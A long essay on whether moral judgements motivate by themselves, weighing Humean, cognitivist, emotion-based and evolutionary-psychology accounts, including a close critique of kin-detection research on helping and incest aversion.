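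A Humean can reply that depression removes a desire, and that this desire, not the judgement, had been motivating the mother. But depression might instead stop a desire from having its usual effect. Arruda (2019), in *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong*, argues that desires motivate through features they have only contingently. If so, the occasional failure to motivate doesn't distinguish beliefs from desires. If the mother lies there in distress about the baby, then by Sinhababu's marks she still has the desire, and something is preventing it from moving her to act. If she feels no distress, even when she pictures the baby's hunger, then the desire seems to have gone while the judgement stayed, and the Humean has the simpler explanation of why she doesn't get up. Depressed people might be in either condition.

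The amoralist is a different problem because he isn't ill. He makes moral judgements competently but doesn't care about them. Some cases are easy to explain away. A criminal hoping for a lighter sentence tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong", but he means only that other people call it wrong. *Moral Motivation* describes a harder case. A woman judges that she ought to work to help the sick and poor, and does so for twenty years. Then she decides that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help, and she isn't depressed, but she is no longer moved. Some philosophers respond by weakening the claim to require only that a related judgement, such as her own earlier one, came with motivation. This allows that her present judgement doesn't move her at all, so it gives up most of what made the original claim interesting.

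Shafer-Landau can accept such people. Nagel can't so easily, because he thinks altruism is a requirement of reason, and an amoralist must therefore be making some kind of mistake. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars that knows it would be wrong to eat his brains and doesn't see why that should stop her. A philosopher who calls the mantis irrational just because the moral facts leave her cold has built the conclusion into the word "rational". McDowell would say that she doesn't see the situation as a virtuous person sees it, but he too needs some independent way of telling. (The closest thing to a real amoralist may be certain patients with damage to the frontal lobes, and researchers dispute whether they qualify.)

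The best evidence for cognitivism is that when people's judgements change, their motivation usually follows. *Moral Motivation* describes Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson argues her out of this view. We would then expect Jones to stop protesting, even though nobody has offered her anything or played on her feelings.

Humeans usually explain this by giving Jones a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith, who sides with the cognitivists on this point, calls such a desire a fetish. He says good people care directly about justice and the welfare of those they love, not merely as ways of doing the right thing. Sigrun Svavarsdóttir replies that one can care about both. Someone might start helping a neighbour out of a desire to be moral, then come to care about him for his own sake. That is believable, and it makes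 the standing desire the most useful hidden desire a Humean could appeal to.

### Could anyone rule out a hidden desire?

Shafer-Landau describes a student who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and enrols in law school. The work doesn't interest her, and she drops out after she discovers in a summer job that she loves carpentry. He thinks her false belief that she wanted to be a lawyer led her to enrol without any desire to be one. Humeans answer that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or that she wanted the prestige or to please her parents.

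Any of these could be true, and people often have such motives without noticing them. But a Humean can keep suggesting new ones. If the student didn't care about her parents' opinion, perhaps she was afraid of being idle. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* objects that this hypothesis is self-fulfilling, because the Humean begins by assuming that she couldn't have acted without a desire.

Pigden, though a Humean, offers a way to test the reply. He thinks of a desire as the basis of many dispositions. Someone who wants to whistle while she works is disposed to whistle, but also to take out her chewing gum. So if the student enrolled to please her parents, she should be inclined to do other things she thinks would please them, and she should lose interest in law if she learns that they wanted her to be a carpenter. If she ignores their other wishes and enrols regardless of what they think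 of lawyers, then she didn't enrol to please them.

We can therefore refute the claim that a particular desire was present if the Humean names it, but not the claim that there was some desire or other, since no list of failed candidates is ever complete. That broader claim could still become less credible if Humeans named their candidates before the person made the judgement in question, and the candidates kept failing Pigden's test while changes in judgement kept predicting what people did. It would then be unreasonable to keep insisting that there must have been a desire somewhere.

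The last desire to rule out would be the mother's standing desire to do what is right. If she has it, she will be inclined to do other things she judges to be right, but we should expect the same if her moral judgements move her directly. Sinhababu would add that she should feel uneasy when she imagines doing wrong, and a cognitivist can answer that the judgement causes the unease as well. The two sides then agree that she is generally ready to be moved by her judgements about what is right, and disagree only about whether to call that readiness a desire.

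Some Humeans think their view should be accepted by default. *Humean Moral Motivation* (2013) argues on evolutionary grounds that, because beliefs and desires are enough to explain why other primates help one another, we shouldn't attribute a special mechanism to humans if the ordinary one could produce the same behaviour. That is a good reason to try the Humean explanation first. But if other primates don't make moral judgements, we can't learn from studying them what such a judgement does in an animal that makes one.

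### Where does the value come from?

Psychologists have their own account of how thought leads to action, called expectancy-value theory. In this theory, a person's motivation depends on how likely she thinks an action is to bring about an outcome and how much she values that outcome.

Edward Tolman developed an early version of this view from work with rats. He argued that a rat in a maze learns what leads to what, not just a series of movements. Rats that wandered through a maze without finding food showed little sign of having learned the route. When the experimenters began leaving food at the end, the rats soon ran to it about as efficiently as rats that had found food there from the start. They had already learned the route, but this knowledge didn't lead them to run to the end until there was something there they valued.

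Suppose the mother thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the all-night shop has milk. On some scale, feeding the baby is worth 10 to her, the walk is worth −3 and staying at home is worth 0. The net value of going is 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, so she should go. If a neighbour tells her that the shop almost always has milk, and her estimate rises to 0.9, the net value becomes 6. If her estimate falls to 0.2, the net value is −1 and she should stay at home.

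The 0.5 represents a belief about means, and Humeans and cognitivists agree about what such beliefs do. They disagree about what the 10 measures. The calculation gives the same result whether the 10 measures how strongly she wants the baby fed, as Humeans hold, or how much she judges that feeding the baby matters, as cognitivists could hold.

John Atkinson, who studied achievement motivation, said more about where the value comes from. He multiplied the chance of success by the incentive value of succeeding, which he set at one minus the chance of success because people take more pride in doing something hard. He then multiplied the result by the strength of the person's motive to achieve. The first two terms give 0.25 when the chance of success is 0.5, but only 0.09 when it is 0.9, so people with a strong motive should prefer tasks of medium difficulty. A belief about difficulty therefore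 helps to set the value, which a cognitivist might welcome. But if a person's motive to achieve is zero, the total is zero however difficult the task, and that motive looks very much like a Humean desire.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham's goal-setting theory starts with a person who already has a goal. Their best-known finding is that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when told to do their best, as long as they have the ability and are committed to the goal. A goal directs their attention, and they work harder and for longer. Often an employer sets the goal, but the instruction works only if the workers commit to it, and we can ask whether desire or judgement leads them to do so. They may want the pay, or they may judge that the work is worth doing well.

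To settle whether the 10 stands for a judgement or a desire, psychologists would need evidence other than whether the mother goes to the shop, because a number inferred from her behaviour only restates what she did. They could ask her how important it is that the baby eats, which sounds like asking for a judgement, or how relieved she would be if it did, which is closer to measuring a desire. Where the two answers differ, they could see which one better predicts what she does. The depressed mother would still be a hard case, because she might give 10 both times and stay in bed. The explanation would be that the effort of getting up now counts for 6 against going instead of 3, which makes the net value −1. On that explanation, she still judges that the baby should eat and still wants it to. But the 6 is also a value, and it may measure how strongly she wants to avoid the effort.

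## The view that emotions supply the push

A mother deciding whether to walk to the all-night shop has time to consider how likely it is to have milk. If her baby started choking, she would cross the room before considering anything. Some psychologists and philosophers think that an emotion moves her in the second case, and that explaining her action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it leaves out most of what happens.

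William James thought this got the order backwards. In his 1884 theory, an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes and movements that instinct has already set off, so the mother's alarm can't explain why she jumped up. John Dewey replied that if fear and anger contributed nothing to running away and attacking, it would be hard to see why we care about them so much. He said that when we call someone resentful, we mainly mean he is ready to act in certain ways. In *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, Scarantino traces a large family of later theories back to this reply.

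### Instincts and readiness to act

The psychologist William McDougall proposed in 1908 that an instinct has three parts: a tendency to notice a certain kind of thing, a characteristic emotional excitement, and an impulse to act. The parental instinct combines noticing a child in distress, tender emotion, and an impulse to protect the child. Learning can change what sets off an instinct and which movements follow, so a parent can come to respond to a light on a baby monitor by warming a bottle. McDougall thought that the emotional core stays the same.

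Silvan Tomkins went further in 1962, claiming that hunger alone doesn't make people eat. He thought that hunger only signals a need for food, and that people eat because the lack of food distresses them and eating reduces the distress. But people who only wanted to end an unpleasant feeling could do so in other ways. The philosopher Scarantino raises this problem for a similar theory of Jesse Prinz's. A man who is afraid of a tiger could end his fear with a calming pill, but his fear makes him want to get away from the tiger. Similarly, a mother distressed by her baby's crying could put in earplugs if she only wanted to end her distress.

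In his 1986 theory, Nico Frijda avoids this problem by building the aim into the emotion. He defines emotions as changes in a person's readiness to act towards something. Fear is a tendency to get out of the thing's reach, and anger is a tendency to attack it, for example with a punch, an insult or a report to the police. Joy and sadness have no such aim, since a joyful person is ready to engage with almost anything and a sad person with almost nothing. The readiness can also be mental, as when someone who regrets a decision keeps going over it.

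Plenty of tendencies aren't emotional, such as Scarantino's tendency to order spicy food in Thai restaurants. Frijda thinks a tendency becomes emotional when it has "control precedence", meaning it interrupts what the person is doing, holds her attention, prepares her body and persists despite interruptions. The mother of the choking baby drops her phone mid-sentence. She can still hold back, though, which is how Frijda distinguishes her readiness from a reflex. She might stop herself from reaching blindly into the baby's mouth because a first-aid instructor once told her not to.

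Control precedence partly answers Elizabeth Duffy's old complaint that psychologists who treat emotions as motives can't say how emotions differ from other motives. But severe hunger also interrupts people and holds their attention, so the line between emotions and drives is still blurred. Eder (2017) objects in *From boxology to theory* that accounts like McDougall's and Frijda's typically lack a model of the mechanism that leads from motivation to movement.

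### Panksepp and the SEEKING system

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist, looked for the mechanism below the brain's cortex. He argued that all mammals share seven emotional systems there, and he wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. The SEEKING system runs from the midbrain through the hypothalamus to the front of the brain and depends heavily on dopamine. Panksepp thought it gets an animal to explore and to pursue what it needs, such as food, a mate or a way out.

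Panksepp's case rests largely on brain stimulation. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and found that the rats would press a lever repeatedly for a brief pulse of current. Many researchers concluded that the current gave the rats pleasure. Panksepp pointed out that rats stimulated along the SEEKING pathway sniff, move forward and search, as if they were eagerly looking for something rather than enjoying something they had. Elliot Valenstein and his colleagues stimulated the hypothalamus of rats that had food, water or wood to gnaw. If a rat ate during stimulation and the experimenters took away the food, it often began to drink or gnaw instead, although the electrode hadn't moved. Panksepp took this to mean that the current produced a general urge to seek, and that the surroundings determined how the rat acted on it.

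These experiments are good evidence about causes, because the experimenter starts the behaviour by turning on the current. They also fit poorly with the idea that action always begins with a desire for a particular outcome. A Humean could call the rat's urge a desire, but an odd one, since the rat seems ready to direct it at whatever is nearby. Whether the urge is an emotion is less clear. Panksepp thought the animals feel it, because they work to turn the current on, but an animal might want something without liking it.

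### Scarantino's two men and a tiger

Scarantino's *The Motivational Theory of Emotions* (2014) contains the most direct argument against the Humean theory. In its example, Regular Matt, who works in a bank, and Twin Matt, a marine whose training has taught him not to feel fear, are visiting a circus after hours when a tiger escapes. Both believe the tiger is dangerous, want to avoid danger, and believe they can get away by running.

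Twin Matt remembers where the exit is and picks up a small child on his way there. When he finds the door locked, he remembers from a documentary that it is best to stand still and not look at the tiger, and he does both. Regular Matt trembles, forgets the exit he has just come through, mistakes a shadow for a second tiger and tramples the child. He also remembers the documentary, but he can't bring himself to stand still, and he climbs a tree well within the tiger's reach. Scarantino argues that beliefs and desires can't explain why only one of the men acts out of fear, because both men have the same ones.

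He thinks Frijda's tendency with control precedence is the missing ingredient. It gives Regular Matt the general goal of getting to safety. His ordinary reasoning then has to find a means and check it against his other goals, while the fear limits what he can attend to. The same arrangement explains why a man whose boss has insulted him might slap the boss, write a letter of complaint the next day or decide that his career matters more.

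Scarantino adds that fear represents the tiger both as dangerous and as something to be avoided, which makes fear rather like a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Critics of besires, such as Bauer, reply that animals as complex as humans would instead have two representations working together.

The example doesn't support the claim that every action needs an emotion, since Twin Matt acts without any fear, and acts better. Scarantino doesn't make that claim, and he doesn't think that emotions have to involve feelings. He says that someone who takes a beta blocker because she expects to be nervous during a speech isn't acting on an emotion, since she isn't nervous yet. He offers an explanation of how people act when they are afraid or angry.

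### Liking a shape without recognising it

In the 1980s the psychologists Robert Zajonc and Richard Lazarus argued about whether emotional reactions depend on earlier thought. Zajonc claimed that these reactions can come before the perceiving and reasoning usually assumed to produce them. His best-known evidence comes from *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980). In that study, 24 people saw ten irregular octagons five times each, in dim light, for a thousandth of a second at a time. They then saw ten pairs of octagons, each pairing an old shape with a new one for one second, and were asked which shape they liked better and which had appeared before.

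People correctly identified the old shape 48 per cent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. But they preferred it 60 per cent of the time, and they were more confident about what they liked than about what they had seen. Only 5 of the 24 recognised old shapes at better than chance, while 16 preferred them. The effect is small, about one extra pair in ten, but there is other evidence for it. In *Mere Exposure*, a later review, Zajonc reports that repeated exposure increases liking across cultures, species and many kinds of stimuli, and that recognition memory can't explain the increase.

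Lazarus (1984), in *On the primacy of cognition*, questioned whether a sensory preference counts as an emotion. He thought an emotion requires an appraisal, an evaluation of what is at stake for the person. Lazarus (1991), in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, calls appraisal necessary and sufficient for emotion, and knowledge necessary but not sufficient. A neighbour who hears the baby through the wall might know as well as the mother does that it is hungry, but only the mother is alarmed, because her own baby is at stake. Appraisals can be instant and unconscious. Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, argues that Zajonc's work led many readers to misunderstand what appraisals are.

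Much of this dispute was about what "cognition" means. The octagon experiment shows that people can like things without conscious recognition or deliberate inference, but nobody could like anything without cognition if the word covers any processing of information. Even if it means only forming and storing representations, people must have stored something about the old octagons to prefer them. Gordon and Holyoak (1983) point out that people also learn unconsciously from mere exposure. In an experiment they describe, people looked at strings of letters that followed hidden rules, and could later judge which strings obeyed the rules.

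Two factual questions remain however we use the word. One is whether the brain processes liking partly separately from recognition, and the octagon experiment is some evidence that it does. The other is whether a full emotion, such as fear, can occur without any evaluation of what the situation means for the person. The experiment can't settle that, because the participants had nothing at stake. It also provides little evidence about motivation, since saying which octagon one prefers takes almost no effort.

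### Barrett's challenge

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that fear and anger have special mechanisms. She thinks the brain constructs emotions from general-purpose ingredients, including pleasant or unpleasant affect and learned concepts. A racing heart might be part of fear before a medical test and part of excitement before a wedding. If she is right, no fixed circuit produces all and only the episodes we call fear.

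Her main evidence is how much these episodes vary. Researchers have looked for a facial expression, bodily change, pattern of brain activity or behaviour that always goes with fear and with nothing else, and Scarantino reports growing agreement that there isn't one. This is a serious problem for Paul Ekman's theory, in which each basic emotion automatically produces its own set of facial and bodily responses. It is less of a problem for Frijda and Scarantino, who expect people to express anger at a boss and anger at a jammed printer in different ways.

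But if anger can lead to almost anything, the theory is hard to test. Agnes Moors, another psychologist, warns that the more broadly we describe a tendency, the less we can predict from it. If anger is just a tendency to respond negatively to obstacles, then shouting, sulking and writing a letter would all confirm that someone is angry. Scarantino agrees that theorists like him need to predict which behaviour will occur in which situation.

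Panksepp replied to Barrett with the stimulation experiments, in which current at some sites below the cortex makes a cat attack and at others makes it flee. Barrett's side answers that these are circuits for attacking and fleeing, and that none of them is the circuit for fear, because a threatened animal may freeze, flee or fight and uses different circuits for each. This seems a good reason not to name the circuits after emotions. But Panksepp could accept this argument and still be right that activity below the cortex can start complex behaviour, which is the part of his view that matters most for motivation.

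### Moors's challenge

In *Demystifying Emotions*, Moors proposes that striving for goals explains all kinds of behaviour and feelings, including the ones we call emotional. The alternative to a goal-directed process is a stimulus-driven one, in which a sight or sound triggers an action regardless of how much the person currently values the outcome. Psychologists have often taken the speed of emotional behaviour as a sign that it is stimulus-driven.

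Moors and her colleagues argue that a fast process can still be goal-directed. To test whether a behaviour is goal-directed, researchers have to change the value of its outcome, or how likely that outcome seems, and see whether the behaviour changes. Moors and her colleagues say that the behaviour does change in most studies strict enough to test this. In one study, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave rats a food they had learned to work for, then made them ill. Afterwards, the rats did less of what had earned them that food.

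Moors is right that speed doesn't show that behaviour is stimulus-driven. But a rat working for food is very different from a man running from a tiger, and we would need similar tests on frightened people to know whether most emotional behaviour is goal-directed.

Scarantino can accept much of this, since in his theory a frightened person also chooses means to a goal. He and Moors disagree about whether a special emotional program sets the goal. In *Do Emotions Cause Actions*, Scarantino replies to other sceptics, who say that emotions come too late to cause actions or that people often have an emotion and do nothing. The second objection is weak, because smoking causes cancer even though many smokers never get it. In *Emotion in Action*, Ridderinkhof combines the two approaches. An appraisal produces Frijda's readiness to act, and the person then values each possible action by how likely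 it is to achieve the goal.

### Emotions as modulators of desire

In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip (2022) tries to reconcile the Humean theory with the evidence about emotional action. He proposes that an emotion strengthens some desires, weakens others and sometimes creates new ones. The person then acts on a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, as the Humean theory holds.

Yip thinks fear acts directly on specific desires, instead of giving Regular Matt a general desire for safety and leaving him to work out how to satisfy it. Matt comes to want very strongly to move away from the tiger, perhaps more strongly than he wants to be safe. These desires can conflict, for instance if the nearest exit is behind the tiger. He knows that standing still would be safer, but it wouldn't satisfy his stronger desire. He acts quickly because one desire far outweighs the rest and he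 can see an obvious way to satisfy it, so he has little to deliberate about. Yip explains why Matt watches the tiger and forgets the exit by borrowing Sinhababu's point that desires direct attention. The trembling is a separate effect of the fear.

Yip therefore denies that the two Matts have the same desires. Scarantino had already considered the reply that Regular Matt's desire to escape is stronger, and answered that both men want to escape more than they want anything else. But Yip argues that fear gives Regular Matt a further desire, which Twin Matt lacks or has only weakly. This seems a good answer to me, although it would be too easy if Yip could explain every foolish thing a frightened person does by saying that fear made him want to do it.

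In Rosalind Hursthouse's example, Jane is furious with Joan, so she tears at a photo of Joan and gouges out the eyes, without trying to achieve anything further. Smith says that Jane just wants to tear the photo, but Peter Goldie objects that this doesn't explain why anger would make anyone want that. Yip suggests that because people learn not to attack each other, they can come to associate anger with a desire to attack a substitute. This explanation depends on what happened to Jane as she grew up, so evidence about her past could count against it. *Voodoo Dolls and Angry Lions*, by Scarantino and Nielsen, instead looks to the emotion to explain such actions. Elsewhere, Scarantino attributes them to conflicting or thwarted motivations.

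Wiegman objects that a desire should stop motivating someone once she has satisfied it, but Jane may still be angry and go on tearing. Yip replies that Jane might want to be destroying Joan's things, a desire she satisfies only while she keeps going. Or Jane might satisfy a desire to humiliate Joan but stay angry because she needs an apology.

Yip's best argument for including desires is that emotions can conflict. If a large man steals your wallet, you may want both to hit him and to get away. You need some way to recognise that hitting him would put you in more danger, and a system that combines beliefs and desires can do that.

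On his proposal, the Humeans' main claim holds even for the most emotional actions, but emotion theorists are also right about a good deal. An emotion isn't a belief, a desire or a combination of them, and it can create a desire without any reasoning. We can't fully explain what Jane does without mentioning her anger. Sinhababu can accept this too, since he restricts only how reasoning changes desires.

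Suppose the baby has a fever, and the mother thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the all-night shop has the right medicine. With the same values as for the milk, 10 for getting it and −3 for the walk, the net value of going is 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so she should stay at home. If fear raises the 10 to 40, the net value is 0.2 × 40 − 3 = 5 and she should go, even though she still thinks the chance is 0.2. Moors could explain this in much the same way, because she also allows that emotional effects can come from changes in how much an outcome is worth.

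A harder case for both of them would be a mother who knows that the shop is closed and runs there anyway. She has no chance of getting the medicine, so valuing it more could not make the trip worthwhile. Yip could say that fear gave her a desire to be doing something, but he would need evidence of that desire other than her running to the shop.

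## The view that evolved computations join feeling and thought

Fear raised the value of the baby's medicine from 10 to 40, but neither number was printed on the packet. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wanted to know how a brain arrives at such numbers. Evolutionary psychologists work out which problems ancestral humans had to solve repeatedly, then look for mechanisms in the mind that solve them. *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation*, which Tooby and Cosmides wrote with colleagues in 2008, applies this approach to why people do things.

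They start from Hume's view that factual knowledge alone doesn't motivate anyone. "Encyclopedias have no motivations," they write. They add that value isn't out in the world for people to perceive. A man may attract many women and disgust his sister without any of them being mistaken about him. So each brain has to compute values for itself, and these values can't be true or false.

Tooby and colleagues assume that Hume was right and don't answer Huemer's objection that a belief about what is good differs from the facts in an encyclopedia.

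The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that cognition exists to form true beliefs, and that scientists could study it without studying what people want. Tooby and colleagues think this separation of thought from motivation has held psychology back, because the same evolved program often estimates a fact and uses it to set a value. If they are right, motivation is both emotional and cognitive.

### Stored magnitudes

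An internal regulatory variable is a stored magnitude that evolved programs use to compute what to value. Uncontroversial examples include the levels of fluid and energy in the body that control thirst and hunger. Tooby and colleagues propose that the brain also stores magnitudes for social life, including how closely related someone is to you, how much they could harm you in a fight, and how much they would give up for you.

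Their simplest example is looking for food. Researchers can predict which foods hunter-gatherers will go after from four quantities: calories per gram, the size of a typical item, how long it takes to find, and how long it takes to catch and prepare. Models that use all four predict better than models that use calories alone. Tooby and colleagues infer that a forager's brain stores these four magnitudes, or stand-ins for them, for mongongo nuts, acacia beetles and every other food. This doesn't quite follow, because a forager who just remembered which foods had been worth the trouble would make many of the same choices with only one number per food.

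Tooby and colleagues insist that these variables aren't beliefs or desires. A woman's brain might store a high estimate of her relatedness to a man she grew up with, even though she correctly believes that he was adopted. The estimate isn't a desire either, because it doesn't by itself dispose her to bring anything about and has effects only through the programs that use it.

Still, an estimate of relatedness can be wrong, as it is here, so it has something like a belief's direction of fit. In the team's diagram, one component estimates relatedness, another uses the estimate to set a value, and others turn that value into feelings and actions. Fact and value are joined in that neither of the first two components would be much use without the other, but we can still tell which one estimates the fact and which one sets the value. So the question "emotional or cognitive?" may have an answer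 for each part, even if it is a bad question about the whole system.

### When a magnitude becomes a feeling

Some magnitudes never become feelings. When oxygen in the blood runs low, the kidneys release a hormone that makes more red blood cells mature, and nobody feels it happening. But when carbon dioxide rises too quickly relative to oxygen, someone reading under the covers feels that she is suffocating, so she stops reading and shifts about until the feeling goes away. The feeling can guide her because it weakens as the gases return to normal.

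Estimated relatedness doesn't seem to have a feeling of its own, but it affects how strongly people feel other things. A high estimate should make someone more willing to help a brother and more disgusted at the thought of sex with him.

Tooby and colleagues suggest that feeling is a format in which the brain makes a magnitude available to many programs at once. They compare it to colour, which makes information about surfaces available well beyond the visual system. They expect feeling to be most useful when a person has no ready answer to a choice, or when two systems motivate her to do incompatible things. Someone who sees an advertisement for ice cream can imagine the ice cream's richness and the trek across town to get it, and compare how the two feel before she acts. If she has faced a choice many times, her brain can store the conclusion, such as "don't bother with that food", and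 she can act on it without feeling anything.

On this account, the felt-emotion claim is false, because stored values can guide action without being felt, but some version of the valuation claim is true. The account also helps explain why the mother feels only tired on her fortieth bad night. By then, "feed the baby" is probably a stored conclusion. If the baby has a fever and she has to choose between going out for medicine and staying by the cot, she has no stored conclusion to act on, and her feelings should return. This prediction is more definite than the claim that the crying has become less vivid.

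The account doesn't explain why making a magnitude widely available should feel like anything. Tooby and colleagues accept that this puzzle is unsolved, but reply that vision scientists learned a great deal about seeing without solving it.

### A rule for helping

A welfare trade-off ratio, or welfare weight, is how much one person counts another's welfare relative to her own. If Anna's weight for Ben is 0, his welfare counts for nothing with her, and if it is 1, it counts as much as her own. On the theory, she helps him when

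C < w × B

where C is what helping costs her, B is how much he benefits and w is her weight for him. Suppose helping would cost her 3 and benefit him 8:

- If Ben is her full brother and w is 0.5, then w × B = 4. The cost is less than 4, so she helps.
- If Ben is her first cousin and w is 0.125, then w × B = 1. The cost is more than 1, so she doesn't.

For the same loss to herself, she would help a cousin only if he gained more than 24. Likewise, she would take a benefit that harms Ben only if her gain were greater than w times his loss. She would not take a gain of 3 that made him lose 8 if he were her brother, but she would if he were her cousin.

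The weights of 0.5 and 0.125 come from the biologist William Hamilton's work on how selection acts on relatives. In a population where nobody gives any weight to relatives' welfare, a mutation might appear that makes its carriers weight a relative's welfare by r, their degree of relatedness. For a rare mutation, r is the chance that the relative inherited it from the same recent ancestor as the carrier, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

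Now measure costs and benefits in offspring. If a carrier helps her brother, she has 3 fewer offspring and he has 8 more. There is a 1/2 chance that he carries the mutation too, so on average carriers gain 4 offspring through him and lose 3 through her. (Each carrier's child has the same chance of inheriting the mutation, so that chance makes no difference to the comparison.) If she helps her cousin, carriers gain only 1 and lose 3. The mutation therefore does best if its carriers help exactly when

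C < r × B

This is Hamilton's rule, and it is the same as the rule for helping with w set equal to r.

Tooby and colleagues think kinship sets only a minimum weight. Anna might give an unrelated friend a high weight because the friend returns favours, or give a bully a high weight because he could hurt her. They therefore distinguish an intrinsic weight, which guides what she does when nobody will find out, from a public weight, which guides what she does when the other person can see and respond.

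Hamilton's rule describes which weights selection favours, not what Anna wants. Its costs and benefits are effects on reproduction, which she can't observe. At most she has evolved ways of estimating how much food, time or danger matters to each of them, and she can use them without caring how many descendants anyone has.

### Recognising a sibling

Anna can't see Ben's genes, so her brain needs other evidence that he is her brother, both to give him the right weight and to avoid inbreeding. If Anna carries a harmful recessive gene, a full brother has a 1/2 chance of carrying it too, and each of them would have a 1/2 chance of passing it to a child they had together. The child would therefore have a 1/8 chance of inheriting two copies. Tooby and colleagues calculate that, if people typically carry enough of these genes to kill a person twice over if that person had two copies of each, a quarter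 of the offspring of sibling incest would die.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, tested their theory that a single stored estimate of relatedness affects both helping and sexual aversion. If so, any evidence that raises the estimate should make people more helpful towards a sibling and more disgusted at the idea of sex with them. Friendship could explain the helping, but it would hardly explain the disgust.

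More than 600 people, mostly in their late teens and early twenties, filled in questionnaires about their families. They did some or all of the following:

- 154 people said how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them, which gave 287 pairs of siblings.
- 186 people ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. The analysis used the 74 who had exactly one sibling of the opposite sex.
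- 455 people rated how disgusting they would find kissing or having sex with a sibling. Nearly all the women gave the highest rating, so the analysis used only the 191 men.
- 375 of these people also ranked eight acts by how disgusting they were, including sexual contact with a sibling. The analysis used the 243 who had one sibling of the opposite sex.

Lieberman and colleagues expected people to rely on two cues to recognize siblings. The first is seeing your mother care for a newborn, which would have been excellent evidence among hunter-gatherers that the baby was your brother or sister. Younger siblings can't use this cue to recognize older ones, because they weren't alive when the older ones were babies. They have to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two lived together while growing up.

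The table gives the correlations between years of living together and each measure, depending on whether the first cue was available.

| Measure | Did not see mother care for sibling as a newborn | Saw mother care for sibling as a newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Judging sibling incest wrong | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, rated (men) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |

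People without the first cue were more helpful and more averse to incest the longer they had lived with a sibling, but the length of time made no significant difference among people with the cue. On a helping scale from 0 to 16, people with the first cue averaged 8.5 and the others averaged 7.0. Lieberman and colleagues estimated from where the fitted lines crossed that it takes 14 to 18 years of living together to match the effect of the first cue.

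So the effects of the two cues don't add up. If each cue fed directly into helping and disgust, extra years together should increase both, whether or not someone had seen the mother with the baby. Lieberman and colleagues infer that some mechanism first combines the cues into a single estimate, ignoring the years together if the person has the better evidence of having seen the mother with the baby, and then passes that estimate to both systems. The interaction was significant for three of the four measures, but not for moral judgements (p = 0.12), which had the fewest participants.

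### How strong is the evidence?

It's impressive that attitudes to things as different as donating a kidney and incest follow a similar pattern, and it's hard to think of another theory that would have predicted this. The researchers also ruled out some simple alternatives. People who had lived longer with a sibling didn't describe themselves as more generous in general. And years spent living with a sibling of the same sex didn't predict opposition to incest, though they should have if the years were just a sign of a stable or traditional family.

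But the study is correlational, and the first cue is hard to isolate. The researchers counted people as having the cue if they had lived with the sibling since its birth and were certain that they had the same biological mother; nobody reported watching their mother with a baby. Only older siblings could qualify, so comparing people with and without the cue mostly means comparing older siblings with younger ones. Only about one in six older siblings lacked the cue, and for them the younger child was almost always a step-sibling or a half-sibling through the father. These older siblings may have helped less because the family treated the child differently, or because they knew that it wasn't a full sibling.

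The researchers tried to answer this by controlling for beliefs about kinship. Among older siblings, the first cue still predicted helping, while beliefs and years together didn't. Among younger siblings, beliefs about their relationship to an older sibling predicted how much they helped, even when the researchers controlled for years together (a partial correlation of 0.29). Years together only marginally predicted helping when they controlled for beliefs (0.12). For incest aversion, years together mattered and beliefs didn't.

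People who knew that an older sibling was adopted or a step-sibling still helped that sibling more the longer they had lived together (a correlation of 0.38). Men in this group were also more disgusted at the thought of sex with an older sister the longer they had lived with her (0.47). Tooby and colleagues conclude that the kin detection system overrides conscious beliefs when the two conflict.

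That is more than the result supports. It rests on 22 pairs of siblings for helping and 16 for disgust, and on one-tailed tests, which count only correlations in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, neither correlation would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Even if both are real, they show only that years of living together matter among step-siblings. To find out whether beliefs matter too, we would need to compare step-siblings with full siblings who had lived together for just as long.

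Some support comes from other researchers. Edward Westermarck suggested in 1891 that growing up together weakens sexual attraction, and anthropologists later tested this on unrelated people raised together. Children who shared a communal nursery seldom married each other, and couples who had grown up in the same household had fewer children and more divorces and affairs. These studies are a useful check on the incest results, but they don't test whether the same estimate controls helping. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, had already compared opposition to incest with family structure and time spent living together, but they were part of the same team. Researchers have continued to treat both cues as plausible, and have also studied whether people use facial resemblance or smell.

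The incest results matter more for the dispute about motivation. If they are right, a person's conscious beliefs about a sibling can affect her aversion less than a magnitude she has never thought about. This counts against the view that people always form their aversions by judging that something is bad. Such judgements might still sometimes move people, as the effect of beliefs on helping suggests.

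### Emotions that coordinate other programs

If a mind has many specialised programs, they can interfere with each other. For example, someone who hears a lion outside shouldn't fall asleep, however tired she is. In *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, Tooby and Cosmides (2008) propose that emotions solve this problem. In their view, an emotion is a program that coordinates other programs, turning some on and others off and adjusting the rest to suit a situation that ancestral humans met repeatedly.

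They describe a woman alone at night who suspects that something is stalking her:

- She hears rustles and creaks that she would normally miss.
- She stops being hungry and no longer cares about impressing anyone.
- She starts to see closets and trees as hiding places.
- She tries to remember where the tree she once climbed was.
- Blood leaves her gut, and she gets ready to hide, run or fight.

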